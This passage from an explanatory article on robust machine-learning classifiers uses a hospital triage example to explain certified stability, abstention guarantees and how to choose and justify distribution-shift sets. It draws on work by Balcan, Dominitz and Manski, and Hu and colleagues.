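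The definition must also specify which answer is correct after a change. If the clerk mistypes 125 as 105, the right answer is still the one for 125. But if the patient has rested and the heart rate really has fallen to 105, the right answer may have changed, in which case a model that kept its old answer would be wrong. Balcan and colleagues define separate losses for these situations.

A hospital that can't assume a perfect rule can still measure the share of test patients for whom the model's answer is both certified stable and correct. At the clinic, where 5% of patients are urgent, a model that labels everyone urgent then scores only 5%, but one that labels no one urgent scores 95%. The hospital should therefore also require a minimum score on urgent patients alone.

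### Guarantees for a program that may decline to answer

In the heart-rate example, a patient with a rate of 114 is urgent under some of the remaining thresholds but not others, so the procedure abstains and leaves the patient to a nurse. Balcan and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee correct answers for more patients from the same records, because for any such patient, two rules that fit all the records disagree.

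This guarantee holds under large shifts. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients and 15% of those at the emergency department have heart rates from 111 to 117. The procedure's answers are correct in both places, but it answers for 98% of patients at the clinic and 85% at the emergency department. The guarantee does depend on the physicians following a heart-rate threshold. If they don't, a seriously ill patient whose medication slows the heart could receive a "guaranteed" answer that is wrong. Balcan and colleagues also extend their results to cases where no candidate is perfect.

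A program that never answers satisfies the same guarantee, since it never gives a wrong answer. Balcan and colleagues exclude it by looking for the procedure that guarantees as many answers as possible. The hospital can require, for example, an error rate of at most 1% among the patients the program answers for and an answer for at least 80% of all patients. It should also check which patients get answers. A program that answers only for people who are obviously well might meet both requirements and leave every difficult case to the nurses. That could still save time, but it would not show that the program can recognise an emergency.

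Abstention can also keep f within a chosen set when the mix of patients changes. Suppose f abstains often enough that the patients it answers of each kind make up a share of all arrivals no more than 1.3 times that kind's share of the test. Each kind then contributes at most 1.3 times the errors it contributed in the test, so f gives wrong answers to at most 1.3 × 3.8%, or 4.9%, of arrivals. After the nursing home opens and 40% of patients are over 70, f would answer about a third of the older patients and all of the younger ones, or 73% of arrivals. The bound assumes that f's error rate for each kind of patient stays the same, but the hospital doesn't need to know which kinds have high error rates.

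### Choosing and defending the set

Dominitz and Manski criticise how researchers usually choose B. Wald started from a full state space, but researchers on robust decisions start with a model or an estimated distribution, add a neighbourhood around it, and then act as if the truth must lie inside. Their articles often don't say whether the neighbourhood contains every state they consider feasible. Dominitz and Manski add that the original models often make strong assumptions, which the neighbourhoods often relax only a little. Manski made much the same criticism in 2019. According to both works, the two approaches agree if the neighbourhood really is the state space, so the objection is to the missing justification, not the mathematics.

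Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting the radius of a distance ball until the model balances accuracy on the training distribution and sensitivity to shifts well. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it can't show that the distribution of next winter's patients, for example, will fall inside the ball. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* also notes that the right amount of robustness is generally unknown, can differ between groups and takes extensive tuning to find.

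The hospital can make a radius easier to judge by translating it into a change in its patients. For one measure of distance, Hu and colleagues show that the highest risk within a radius δ, if δ is not too large, is

the overall error rate + √δ × the standard deviation of the groups' error rates.

The standard deviation weights each group by its size. For f's two age groups it is 5.4 points, so the highest error rate is 3.8% + √δ × 5.4 points. A radius δ of 1 gives 9.2%, the rate the hospital calculated for the nursing home. The two rates match because raising the share of older patients from 10% to 40% is a change of that size. A radius of 0.5 allows a share of 31% and an error rate of 7.6%. The highest error rate stays within 5% only if the radius is at most about 0.05, which corresponds to a share of one sixth. A manager may find it easier to judge whether more than a sixth of the patients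 could soon be over 70 than whether a radius of 0.05 is large enough.

That knowledge can come from past records, plans for new housing, or a neighbouring hospital's announcement that it will close. Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups for the same reason. They suggest grouping cases by when and where they were collected, because cases gathered in the same situation are likely to "share the same destiny" when conditions change. The clinic could group its cases by season, for example, or put patients referred by other clinics in a separate group.

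Once the hospital has stated its set in these terms, it can check the claim that f's error rate stays within 5% while between 5% and 15% of patients are over 70. If error rates within each age group stay the same, the overall rate is highest when 15% of patients are over 70, at 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.7%. But the test was small, and the 95% interval for that figure extends to about 5.7%. The data support the 5% limit only until the share of patients over 70 reaches just under 12%. The hospital can make that narrower claim now, or test f on more patients over 70 before making the wider one.
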